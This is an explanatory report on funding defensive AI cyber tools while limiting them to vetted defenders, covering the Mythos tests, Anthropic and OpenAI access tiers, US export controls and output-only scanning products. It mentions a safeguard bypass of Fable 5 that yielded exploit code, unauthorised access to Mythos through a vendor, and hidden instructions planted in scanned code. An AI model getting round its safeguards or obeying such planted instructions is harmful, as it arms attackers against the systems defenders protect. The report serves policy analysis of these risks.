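# Restricting Defensive AI Tools to Vetted Defenders as a Test for Funding

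## Why a funder would ask who gets the tool

Governments, foundations and companies fund AI tools that protect people from attack, such as programs that search software for flaws, screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences or sort security alerts. Many of these tools would also help attackers. Abilities that serve both sides are called dual-use capabilities, and they complicate funding decisions because a project meant to protect people can still leave attackers better equipped. One proposed remedy, the access criterion, is to judge a defensive project by who will be able to use its tool, its outputs and its model weights (the learned parameters, which anyone with a copy can run). Most experience with this criterion comes from cybersecurity, where AI companies have run large restricted programmes since early 2026.

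The best-known of these programmes began on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at breaking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to check its suspicions, and wrote a bug report with steps to reproduce the flaw and an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets a remote attacker crash any machine that answers over TCP, the internet's standard connection protocol. The thousand runs that produced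 this finding and several dozen others cost under $20,000.

A maintainer needs such a report to write a patch, and OpenBSD has since fixed the flaw. An attacker who got the report first could have used it to take servers offline. Anthropic could not easily have given the model only the skills that help defenders, because it had not trained the model for security work. Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's security skills to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, and report that the gains that improved patching also improved exploitation. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a rerun of the experiment.

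A funder learns little from the stated purpose of a tool like this. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes the same problem with single questions to a chatbot. Someone who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise may be designing a vaccine or a weapon, and the wording is the same in both cases. Because a purpose is easier to invent than a biosafety certificate, Wybitul proposes opening sensitive categories of answer only to people with verified credentials. The scheme is untested, but the reasoning also applies to grants. Even if an applicant sincerely wants to protect hospitals, whoever holds the tool later may not.

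Defensive and offensive uses overlap well beyond flaw-finding. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) identify an offensive use for each stage of cyber defence. Reverse engineering helps an analyst understand malware and helps a thief recover source code. A system that writes and tests patches has much of what it needs to write exploits, and one that installs patches automatically could install malware. Guo and colleagues call these pairs equivalence classes. They base the list on reasoning about what each technique does, and do not establish how much each side gains. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs until it crashes, also raised fears of helping attackers when they were first run at scale. Attackers did use them, but Carlini and colleagues now consider them a critical part of defence. They expect language models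 to eventually favour defenders too, after a transition that may go badly.

A funder hopes to shift the offense-defense balance, which *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), drawing on international relations, defines as the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". Other writers use the term for the damage attacks do, or for how strongly each side is tempted to strike. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews these meanings and concludes that working out which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because the goal is to shift the balance further toward defence either way. A funder needs to know only which way a given project would shift it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, includes investors among those who must make this judgement and warns that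 well-meant work on defence can make the risks worse.

### Four ways to release a tool

A developer with a finished tool can publish it, keep it, or do something in between. Four arrangements cover most of the range.

| Arrangement | Who can use the model | Who receives its outputs | What the developer controls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone, on their own hardware | Anyone | Nothing in copies already downloaded |
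| Public hosted service | Anyone with an account | Anyone with an account | Monitoring, blocking users, withdrawing abilities |
| Vetted users only | Defenders who pass checks on identity, purpose and security | Those defenders, and anyone they pass results to | The same, plus admission |
| Output-only release | The developer or a small operating team | Whoever gets the patch or alert | The model itself, but no output already sent |

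The largest step is from open weights to a hosted service, and *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why. Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled service instead of giving them a copy. It requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from retraining the model or building their own version to escape the use controls. Neither set of controls works once the weights are open. The developer cannot take a copy back if the model later proves more dangerous than expected, and recipients can pass it on.

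Shevlane doubts that a developer could publish most of a tool and hold back only the dangerous part. Know-how has both good and bad applications, and he sees no point at which a user knows enough for only the good ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. Its makers released the model without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it fully.

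At the other end of the scale, the operators keep the model to themselves. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes a version of this in which an attacking AI agent finds and confirms flaws inside an isolated, audited replica of a real system. The operators then turn the record of that work into patch suggestions and regression tests, which check that an old flaw has not come back. The paper treats teaching agents to hack as defensible only with this containment.

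Output-only release restricts access to the model more than any other arrangement, but it can spread the benefits more widely than most, because a patch can go to every user of a program. The access criterion therefore covers the tool, the outputs and the weights separately. Real programmes also mix arrangements. A developer may admit a software company as a vetted user, and the company may then use the restricted model to find a flaw and send the fix to millions of customers who will never use the model.

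### The argument in four premises

The case for funding a restricted tool over an open one, or over none, rests on four premises.

1. **The capability is dual-use.** Attackers would gain from the tool if they had it. "Releasing patches and findings instead of the tool" tests how far this holds for outputs, and "Whether access limits work in biology" tests it outside cybersecurity.
2. **The limit keeps most attackers out.** "How defenders are vetted, and who is left out" examines admission, and "How restricted tools have leaked" examines what happens after it.
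3. **Attackers lack a substitute for some time.** A substitute is another tool of similar ability that they can get without breaking the restriction. "Keeping model weights closed, and how soon substitutes arrive" tests this.
4. **Admitted defenders use that time to reduce harm.** "When a head start helps defenders" covers the theory, and "What happened when selected firms got Mythos first" covers the main evidence.

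The argument needs all four conditions. If attackers gain nothing from a tool, such as a system for offline backups, restricting it only keeps it from people who need protection. A restriction that attackers can get around also keeps the tool from honest users, and it gives defenders no head start, the period in which they have a capability that attackers lack. The same is true if a substitute is available on the first day. Defenders who get a head start but fix nothing are as vulnerable as before and will face stronger attackers.

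Mythos Preview's skill came from general progress, so a funder who turns down a defensive project does not keep the ability out of the world. That makes it more reasonable to fund the project and control who gets the result. But general progress also happens at other companies. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites tests of a second developer's model by the UK government's AI Security Institute, published on 30 April 2026, 23 days after the Mythos announcement. The second model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos, and completed a 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The paper accepts that restrictions give defenders time but disputes how much. Attackers can substitute a rival company's model only once they can use it, so these scores are better evidence of how quickly the capability spread among developers than of when criminals got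 it.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that a head start helps defenders. In its game-theoretic model, defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers in capability but gain nothing when both sides improve together. Attackers only have to find a flaw, write an exploit and strike, while defenders must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Early field evidence also suggests that a head start helps. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that firms with early access to Mythos more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it.

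Secrecy as a default also faces an older objection. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* recounts the legal scholar Peter Swire's view that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and open discussion prompts programmers to fix them. An army, by contrast, has little to learn from outsiders about where it laid its mines. A funder weighing a restriction therefore has to ask whether it would exclude many people who would have helped.

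### What a limit leaves unchanged

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that most AI systems do not inherently favour attack or defence, and that which one they favour depends on how people develop, deploy and control them. Their taxonomy lists raw capability, what a system can do before anyone adds safeguards, separately from who may use it and how its makers distribute it. A vetting scheme changes who may use a tool and how it is distributed, but the tool could still help an attacker who gained access, since a model that finds a flaw for an approved bank would find the same flaw for a thief using the bank's password.

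A funder should therefore assess the harm a restricted tool could do if it were unrestricted, and then ask how likely it is to reach people who were not vetted. The assessment also has to cover the tool's whole life, because someone can reverse the decision to restrict access. A start-up may vet its customers carefully under a grant and drop the checks when it needs revenue, or a buyer may drop them after acquiring the company. Unlike an access list, removing a model's ability to attack would reduce the harm whoever used it, but the Mythos case suggests that this may be hard to do without also damaging its ability to patch.

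Deciding who gets a tool doesn't determine what they will use it to defend. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a forum post on what makes a technology defensive, gives the example of research that makes AI models harder to trick, which would also help a dictator stop dissidents from fooling his censorship software. The post still says that releasing a risky defensive tool can be worthwhile if the developer is very good at predicting who will use it and trusts those people. This condition is close to the access criterion, and it relies heavily on the developer's judgement.

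### Where the idea comes from

Shevlane wrote about AI models in general and aimed to prevent misuse. The idea that technology policy should favour defenders has a separate history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technology development, which means delaying technologies that raise risk and advancing those that lower it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, put more weight on advancing the technologies that lower risk. His term d/acc stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin (2025) explains in *d/acc* that in practice this means building technologies that shift the balance toward defence without handing more power to central authorities.

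That condition puts d/acc in conflict with the access criterion. Buterin wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that the "good guys" are in charge, but a vetting scheme needs someone to decide who the good guys are. He would instead choose technologies that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying, which leads him to favour open tools. Shevlane had anticipated part of this complaint, answering that the company that builds a model need not control access to it, since governments could regulate those decisions or other bodies could make them. This would spread the power to exclude people more widely without removing it.

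*Asymmetry by Design*, a May 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, combines the two lines of thought. It discusses differential access, which means shaping who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The report sets out three approaches, which grow stricter as a model's cyber capabilities grow.

- **Promote Access** suits lower-risk capabilities. Developers open them widely and encourage defenders to adopt them.
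- **Manage Access** suits medium-risk capabilities. Developers control distribution and give some defenders priority.
- **Deny by Default** suits higher-risk capabilities. Only select defenders get them.

Under all three approaches, developers should aim to leave defenders better off. Even Deny by Default supplies a few defenders, because if no defender were allowed to use a capability, everyone would be unprepared for an attacker who stole it or built an equivalent.

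Ee and Kraprayoon, who co-wrote the report, have since complained in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that developers adopted only half of the idea. They say they coined "differential access" to mean the gap between attackers and defenders, which is broader than early or tiered access to a model. Their 2025 report imagined a "rapid response force" of companies central to the software supply chain. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos, looks much like it, and Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation appear in both. But such organisations were already among the best defended. Hospitals, water utilities and port authorities often lack the staff to run a frontier model even if a developer admits them. For now, they benefit from Glasswing mainly through the fixes and products that its members pass on.

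## How defenders are vetted, and who is left out

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with organisations that Anthropic chose itself. Since October, companies, public bodies and individual researchers have also been able to apply for access to Mythos models through a published procedure, the Cyber Verification Program. How well this procedure keeps attackers out depends on what Anthropic checks and how much it can learn from those checks.

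AI companies need an admission procedure because their public models turn away honest security workers along with criminals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". Classifiers, smaller AI systems that stop the model from answering requests that look dangerous, do much of the blocking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets them to stop some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company made them especially cautious for Fable 5, the public version of the model that vetted users know as Mythos 5. A penetration tester, whom clients pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, would run into these blocks constantly. Anthropic uses vetting to decide which users to relax them for.

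### From application to access

Applicants must first prove their identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page last revised in October 2026, requires an individual to have a physical passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. One administrator applies for the organisation, and the approval covers only the account that applied.

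The applicant then describes its security work. For Defense Access, the lowest of three tiers, Anthropic asks what the team does and how it will use the model. Red Team Access also requires evidence. A red team attacks systems with the owner's permission to test them. An in-house red team has to show that its employer runs a serious security programme. It can do this with a current certificate under the ISO/IEC 27001 security standard or a paid bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team names its leader, gives its approximate size and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also supplies professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report.

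A specialist testing firm can qualify with a single credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Anthropic's reviewers prefer evidence they can check independently, such as a public registry entry, and do not usually accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

Specialized Access is for the few teams that test systems whose failure would affect a whole society. They must show they are authorized to test such systems and must list the activities they could not carry out with Red Team Access. Anthropic steers most infrastructure operators to Defense Access, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access.

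| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration tests, imitating known attackers, building exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers; research on the most severe techniques |
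| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, the same key rule, company-domain accounts, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | Everything required for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
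| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Most of the security controls guard against stolen accounts. An API key lets a program use the model without a person signing in, so anyone who steals one can use the model until the key expires. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access and stop accepting long-lived keys there.

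All three tiers include the same models, among them Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. An independent bug hunter with Defense Access and a team attacking a test copy of a payment network can use the same Mythos model behind different classifiers. The separation between tiers therefore depends on how well the classifiers work, which is one reason for Anthropic to vet users even in the lowest tier.

After approval, an organisation usually still has to turn on access for its users. In large organisations, an administrator has to assign it to particular roles or workspaces, and only members of the team named in the application may use the two upper tiers. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. On small-business "Team" plans, however, Defense Access applies automatically to everyone on the account.

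OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how models with different safeguards answer a request for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. With its ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers harmless help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. With the safeguards set for verified defenders, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but still refuses to attack a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of specialists, also writes the tool for attacking the live site. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less, so the company did not expect it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5.

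In every tier of its programme, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The last ban stops only people who reveal their purpose. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, also remain in place.

Anthropic requires approved users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff must be able to review conversations that the automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. Retaining the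 data creates its own security risk, because the record of a bank's penetration test may list weaknesses that the bank has not yet fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage that they control.

If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion". It can also remove participants who use the programme to serve customers without separate approval. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days and meanwhile keeps any lower tier it qualified for. The rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company.

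### OpenAI's attempt at a wider door

OpenAI began admitting defenders before Anthropic announced Mythos. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) deals with the same ambiguity that Wybitul described in biology questions. A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" does not show its purpose, so OpenAI proposed to consider who was making the request.

On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it would extend its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, and more automation over time. It rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported this as a shift in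 emphasis from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

The promise applied mainly to the lower level of access. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that users who passed the photo-ID check still had to fill in a separate form to request OpenAI's best security tools. He saw little difference from Anthropic's approach. OpenAI announced that it would at first limit its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

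By the summer, OpenAI had made Trusted Access part of Daybreak, a wider security initiative that CyberScoop described at its launch as having three levels of model access. The company later named its two restricted tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that Blue is the recommended starting point for most defenders. Under OpenAI's current rules, Blue covers defensive work such as ranking flaws, analysing malware and checking patches. Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations can apply for it. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, requires another approval on top of Red.

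An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid account, pass an identity check and register a physical security key, a small device that confirms who is signing in. OpenAI may still refuse after weighing the intended use, the risk, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor calls for judgement and seems likely to favour applicants who are already prominent.

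Anthropic and OpenAI have partly swapped positions on access since April, when Anthropic offered Mythos only to organisations it had chosen and OpenAI spoke of opening its tools to as many defenders as possible. An individual researcher admitted to Anthropic's lowest tier can now use Mythos 5.2 with relaxed safeguards. With OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, the same researcher would get ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and relaxed ones only on some older models. OpenAI says it is working on extending relaxed safeguards on Astra to Blue users.

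### What the checks can establish

Vetting is good at establishing who an applicant is. A passport and a live selfie tie an account to a person, a registration number ties it to a legal entity, and stored conversations tie particular acts to the account. If someone attacks a hospital with the model's help, the company can cut off the account and investigators have a name to start from. This should deter people with something to lose, such as employees of registered firms. It deters less when the applicant has used a stolen identity or lives where the police will not act.

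Verifying someone's identity does not settle whether a given act is permissible. Kurz (2026), in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, imagines a border where nobody lies. The guards would believe every traveller about who they were, but could still refuse some of them entry. Kurz proposes treating identity and permission as separate questions and requiring stronger identification only for more consequential acts, because requiring the strongest identification from everyone shuts out people who cannot provide it and whose work does not call for it. His proposal exists only on paper, but the tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI follow a similar logic.

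He also argues that an organisation's identity is only as reliable as that of the people accountable for it. Defense Access is weak by this standard because Anthropic verifies the organisation and the applicant, but administrators can then add any number of colleagues. Anthropic relies on each administrator to know those colleagues and to remove them when they leave.

Authorisation is harder to verify than identity. Using the same commands to break into a server can be a routine test or a crime, depending on whether the owner has agreed. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test, but applicants provide this confirmation themselves, and it covers tests not yet planned. OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission.

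No document can establish what an applicant will want next year, and background checks and client references cover only the past. A certificate in offensive security shows that its holder can break into systems, which a capable criminal can also do. An honest tester may later run into debt, fall out with an employer or come under pressure from a government. Companies can respond to such changes only by monitoring use, and monitoring works best when misuse looks different from approved work. A red team's approved work consists of attacks, so misuse by its members will often look similar.

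The applicant's own security is also uncertain. Anthropic asks organisations to declare that their controls are in place. An ISO certificate provides some outside evidence about an in-house red team's employer, but applicants for Defense Access need no such evidence. A company may make an honest declaration and still be hacked, and the hacker would then be using an approved account. A supplier's security can also fail. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* describes how unapproved users reportedly got into Mythos on the day of the Glasswing launch, apparently through a vendor's systems.

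OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the company's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but reduce risk in combination with its other safeguards. That is a reasonable standard, but outsiders cannot yet tell how well either company meets it. Neither company's rules give the share of applicants rejected or the number of approved users later removed for misuse. A funder considering a restricted tool could ask its developer for both figures.

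### Companies as gatekeepers

A strict vetting procedure may keep attackers out but also exclude defenders who should have access. Glasswing raised this worry from the start, because Anthropic chose the members and published only some of their names. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides the company itself, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the group up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Tech Brew complained in April that the public had no full list of members. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic again declined to name the new members when the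 programme grew in June.

Being left out may hurt a company's business as well as its defences. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that security companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos when Fable 5 came out in June. A vendor without access could fall behind a rival that has it, even if the vendor's staff are good. Axios also noted that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from hacking abilities while keeping those abilities from criminals. This commercial interest gives them a reason to favour large customers when two applicants are equally safe, though it does not make the safety argument false.

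OpenAI's first participants were also mostly well-resourced. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies and organisations, eight of them banks or investment firms. Five of the 17 were also Glasswing launch partners. OpenAI did set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, but building such a record takes time and staff.

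The most awkward omission was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American banks, power plants and other operators protect themselves. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that CISA had no access to Mythos Preview two weeks after the launch, although the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying as well as defence, was using the model. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly testing it too. Giving the NSA a flaw-finding model while leaving out CISA, which also warns hospitals, is hard to reconcile with a programme meant for defenders.

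Anthropic may not have been to blame for CISA's delay in getting access. It had briefed CISA on what the model could do. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, but Axios could not say whether turmoil inside the agency had slowed its efforts to get access. According to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), the agency obtained the model in June, but the White House office in charge of cyber policy had still not told it clearly how to use it. Access alone would therefore not have been enough, and the same applies to the hospitals and water utilities that Ee and Kraprayoon worry about.

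The rules can be an obstacle for small organisations. A testing firm that lacks the usual credentials can still apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and either a recent client reference or a redacted work document. A new firm or a tester who works alone cannot meet these conditions. Neither company accepts applications from individuals for penetration testing and exploit development, although independent researchers find many of the flaws that bug bounties pay for. Some of these exclusions are probably justified, since it is harder to fake a company that has existed for a year than a new one.

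### How the companies have responded

Anthropic's main defence is that it started with the organisations where a successful attack would do the most damage. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, subject to its security requirements. They were based in more than 15 countries and added industries largely missing from the first group, including power, water and healthcare. Anthropic conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools eventually. It said that it could not yet release Mythos-level abilities to everyone because, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards that were strong and precise enough.

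Choosing members by the damage an attack on them could cause is defensible when places are scarce, because a fix to an operating system reaches far more people than a fix to one clinic's website. But this criterion leaves out organisations that are easy to attack and serve fewer people, and criminals often prefer easy targets.

In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026), Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software and said that Mythos would reach more defenders through security vendors' products. The October revision of the Cyber Verification Program opened Mythos to individual applicants and moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) announced a programme that sends engineers to work on site with infrastructure operators, along with free regular scans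 for open-source projects that want them. On-site engineers address the shortage of skilled staff, which an access list cannot do. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

OpenAI has responded to the gatekeeper objection by promising objective criteria. In April it also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to official evaluators in the US and the UK. VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* lists later partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions.

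These changes have let in many more defenders, but the companies still decide whom to admit. At the Glasswing launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body combining public and private organisations might eventually be the best place for such work. Anthropic still decides who can use its own models, except in the top tier, where it shares the review with the US government.

### The government's part in admission

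The US government gave itself a role in choosing early users on the same day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". A model is covered if its cyber abilities exceed a threshold that officials set through a classified testing process, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Under the framework, developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other "trusted partners", and would work with officials to select those partners. The order also told the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

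A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* concludes that the executive order gives the government a say in who gets early access. Earlier drafts reportedly gave officials 90 days with a model instead of 30. However, the order lacks selection criteria, and Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that it does not define "trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers can decline to take part and that the order provides no new money for extending tools to states and local authorities. A rural hospital has therefore been promised help but has not been told how to qualify as a trusted partner.

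Government involvement could make admission more accountable and better informed, since officials answer to elected leaders and can draw on intelligence about applicants that a company lacks. It could also leave applicants facing two opaque reviewers instead of one. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, so a European company that wants to use that access to test its own power grid has to satisfy a foreign government whose intelligence agencies may be interested in the grid's weaknesses.

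Ten days after the order, the government also used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners on 9 June. The directive it received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's other models, including Mythos Preview, stayed available.

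The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. In later tests, it found that every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have. Vetted defenders still lost access to Mythos 5, although the weakness was in the public version's safeguards.

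Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

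Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals. The identity checks introduced in October would not solve that problem, because a driving licence does not normally prove nationality and Anthropic verifies most organisations without checking each employee's citizenship. A similar order could therefore force another general shutdown.

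Axios called the resulting regulation "ad hoc". Days before the controls ended, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Both interventions came within a month of an executive order that expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Defenders who rely on one of these models, especially those outside the United States, therefore need a fallback tool, because either the developer or the government can end their access at short notice.

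## Releasing patches and findings instead of the tool

In an output-only release, the operator keeps the restricted model and shares only its results, such as patches, alerts and reports. This can protect organisations that will never use the model themselves. The approach assumes that these outputs help attackers much less than the model would, which is truer of some outputs than others.

Anthropic adopted this approach on a large scale in August 2026, when it put Mythos 5 inside its scanning product, Claude Security, and began helping security vendors build the model into theirs. Anthropic reasoned that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it toward harmful work. Someone who receives only a patch has far less opportunity to steer the model.

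### From scan to patch

Anthropic launched Claude Security's Mythos scans as a public beta for companies on its Enterprise plan. An administrator turns on the product, and a user picks a repository, which holds a program's source code. Mythos 5 reads the code and looks for flaws. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, describes a second stage that tries to prove or disprove each result and discards false alarms.

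The user then receives a list of weaknesses, each with its type, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. To apply a fix, the user opens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs only the models that the organisation already has. A person must approve every patch. The user cannot ask Mythos follow-up questions, so a request to turn a listed weakness into an exploit would have to go to another model, with that model's safeguards.

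Vendors' products can be narrower still. Anthropic gives the example of a repair tool that runs Mythos in the background and shows the customer only a list of suggested patches. Anthropic and its partners also check that the model stays within its task. They need such checks even when customers can't type prompts, because a malicious customer could hide instructions in the code they give the model to read.

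The weakest point may be whose code the customer scans. Anthropic presents Claude Security as a scanner for "code you own", but its August announcement describes no check of ownership. This matters most for open-source software, which anyone can copy. A plugin version, also listed as Anthropic's *Claude Security*, runs on programmers' own machines and works on "any repository you can clone", presumably with whichever model the programmer already has. A customer who used Mythos to scan someone else's widely used program could receive a list of its flaws. He would still have to write the exploits, but he would not have to find the flaws himself. An operator could reduce this risk by asking for proof that the customer controls the repository, or by also sending any flaws in public code to its maintainers.

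### Rules for selling products built on Mythos

A security firm that wants to use a Mythos model to serve customers needs its own place in an access tier and separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic sorts these services and products by how directly customers can access the model.

In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and review the finished work before the customer sees it. With a constrained product, customers run the tool themselves but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Such a product must serve defensive work at the level of Defense Access, and Anthropic must be able to retain the data. Any other product that customers use, such as an assistant they can prompt, is unconstrained, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for unconstrained products. Applicants for the two permitted types describe what they offer and how customers will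 use it, and name a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

These rules mainly control who directs the model and do less to limit what the customer receives. A penetration-testing firm running a managed service might deliver a report that includes working exploits for the client's systems, to prove that the weaknesses are real. The firm's staff would have reviewed the report, but it would still be useful to a thief who stole it from the client. A constrained product should produce less dangerous material, but nobody has to read each result before it goes out, so its safety depends on how well the vendor designed the interface. Claude Security's rule that a person must approve every patch does not fill this gap, because the approver works for the customer. The rule protects the customer from bad patches but does not stop a malicious customer from using the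 product to harm others.

### When the operator picks the target

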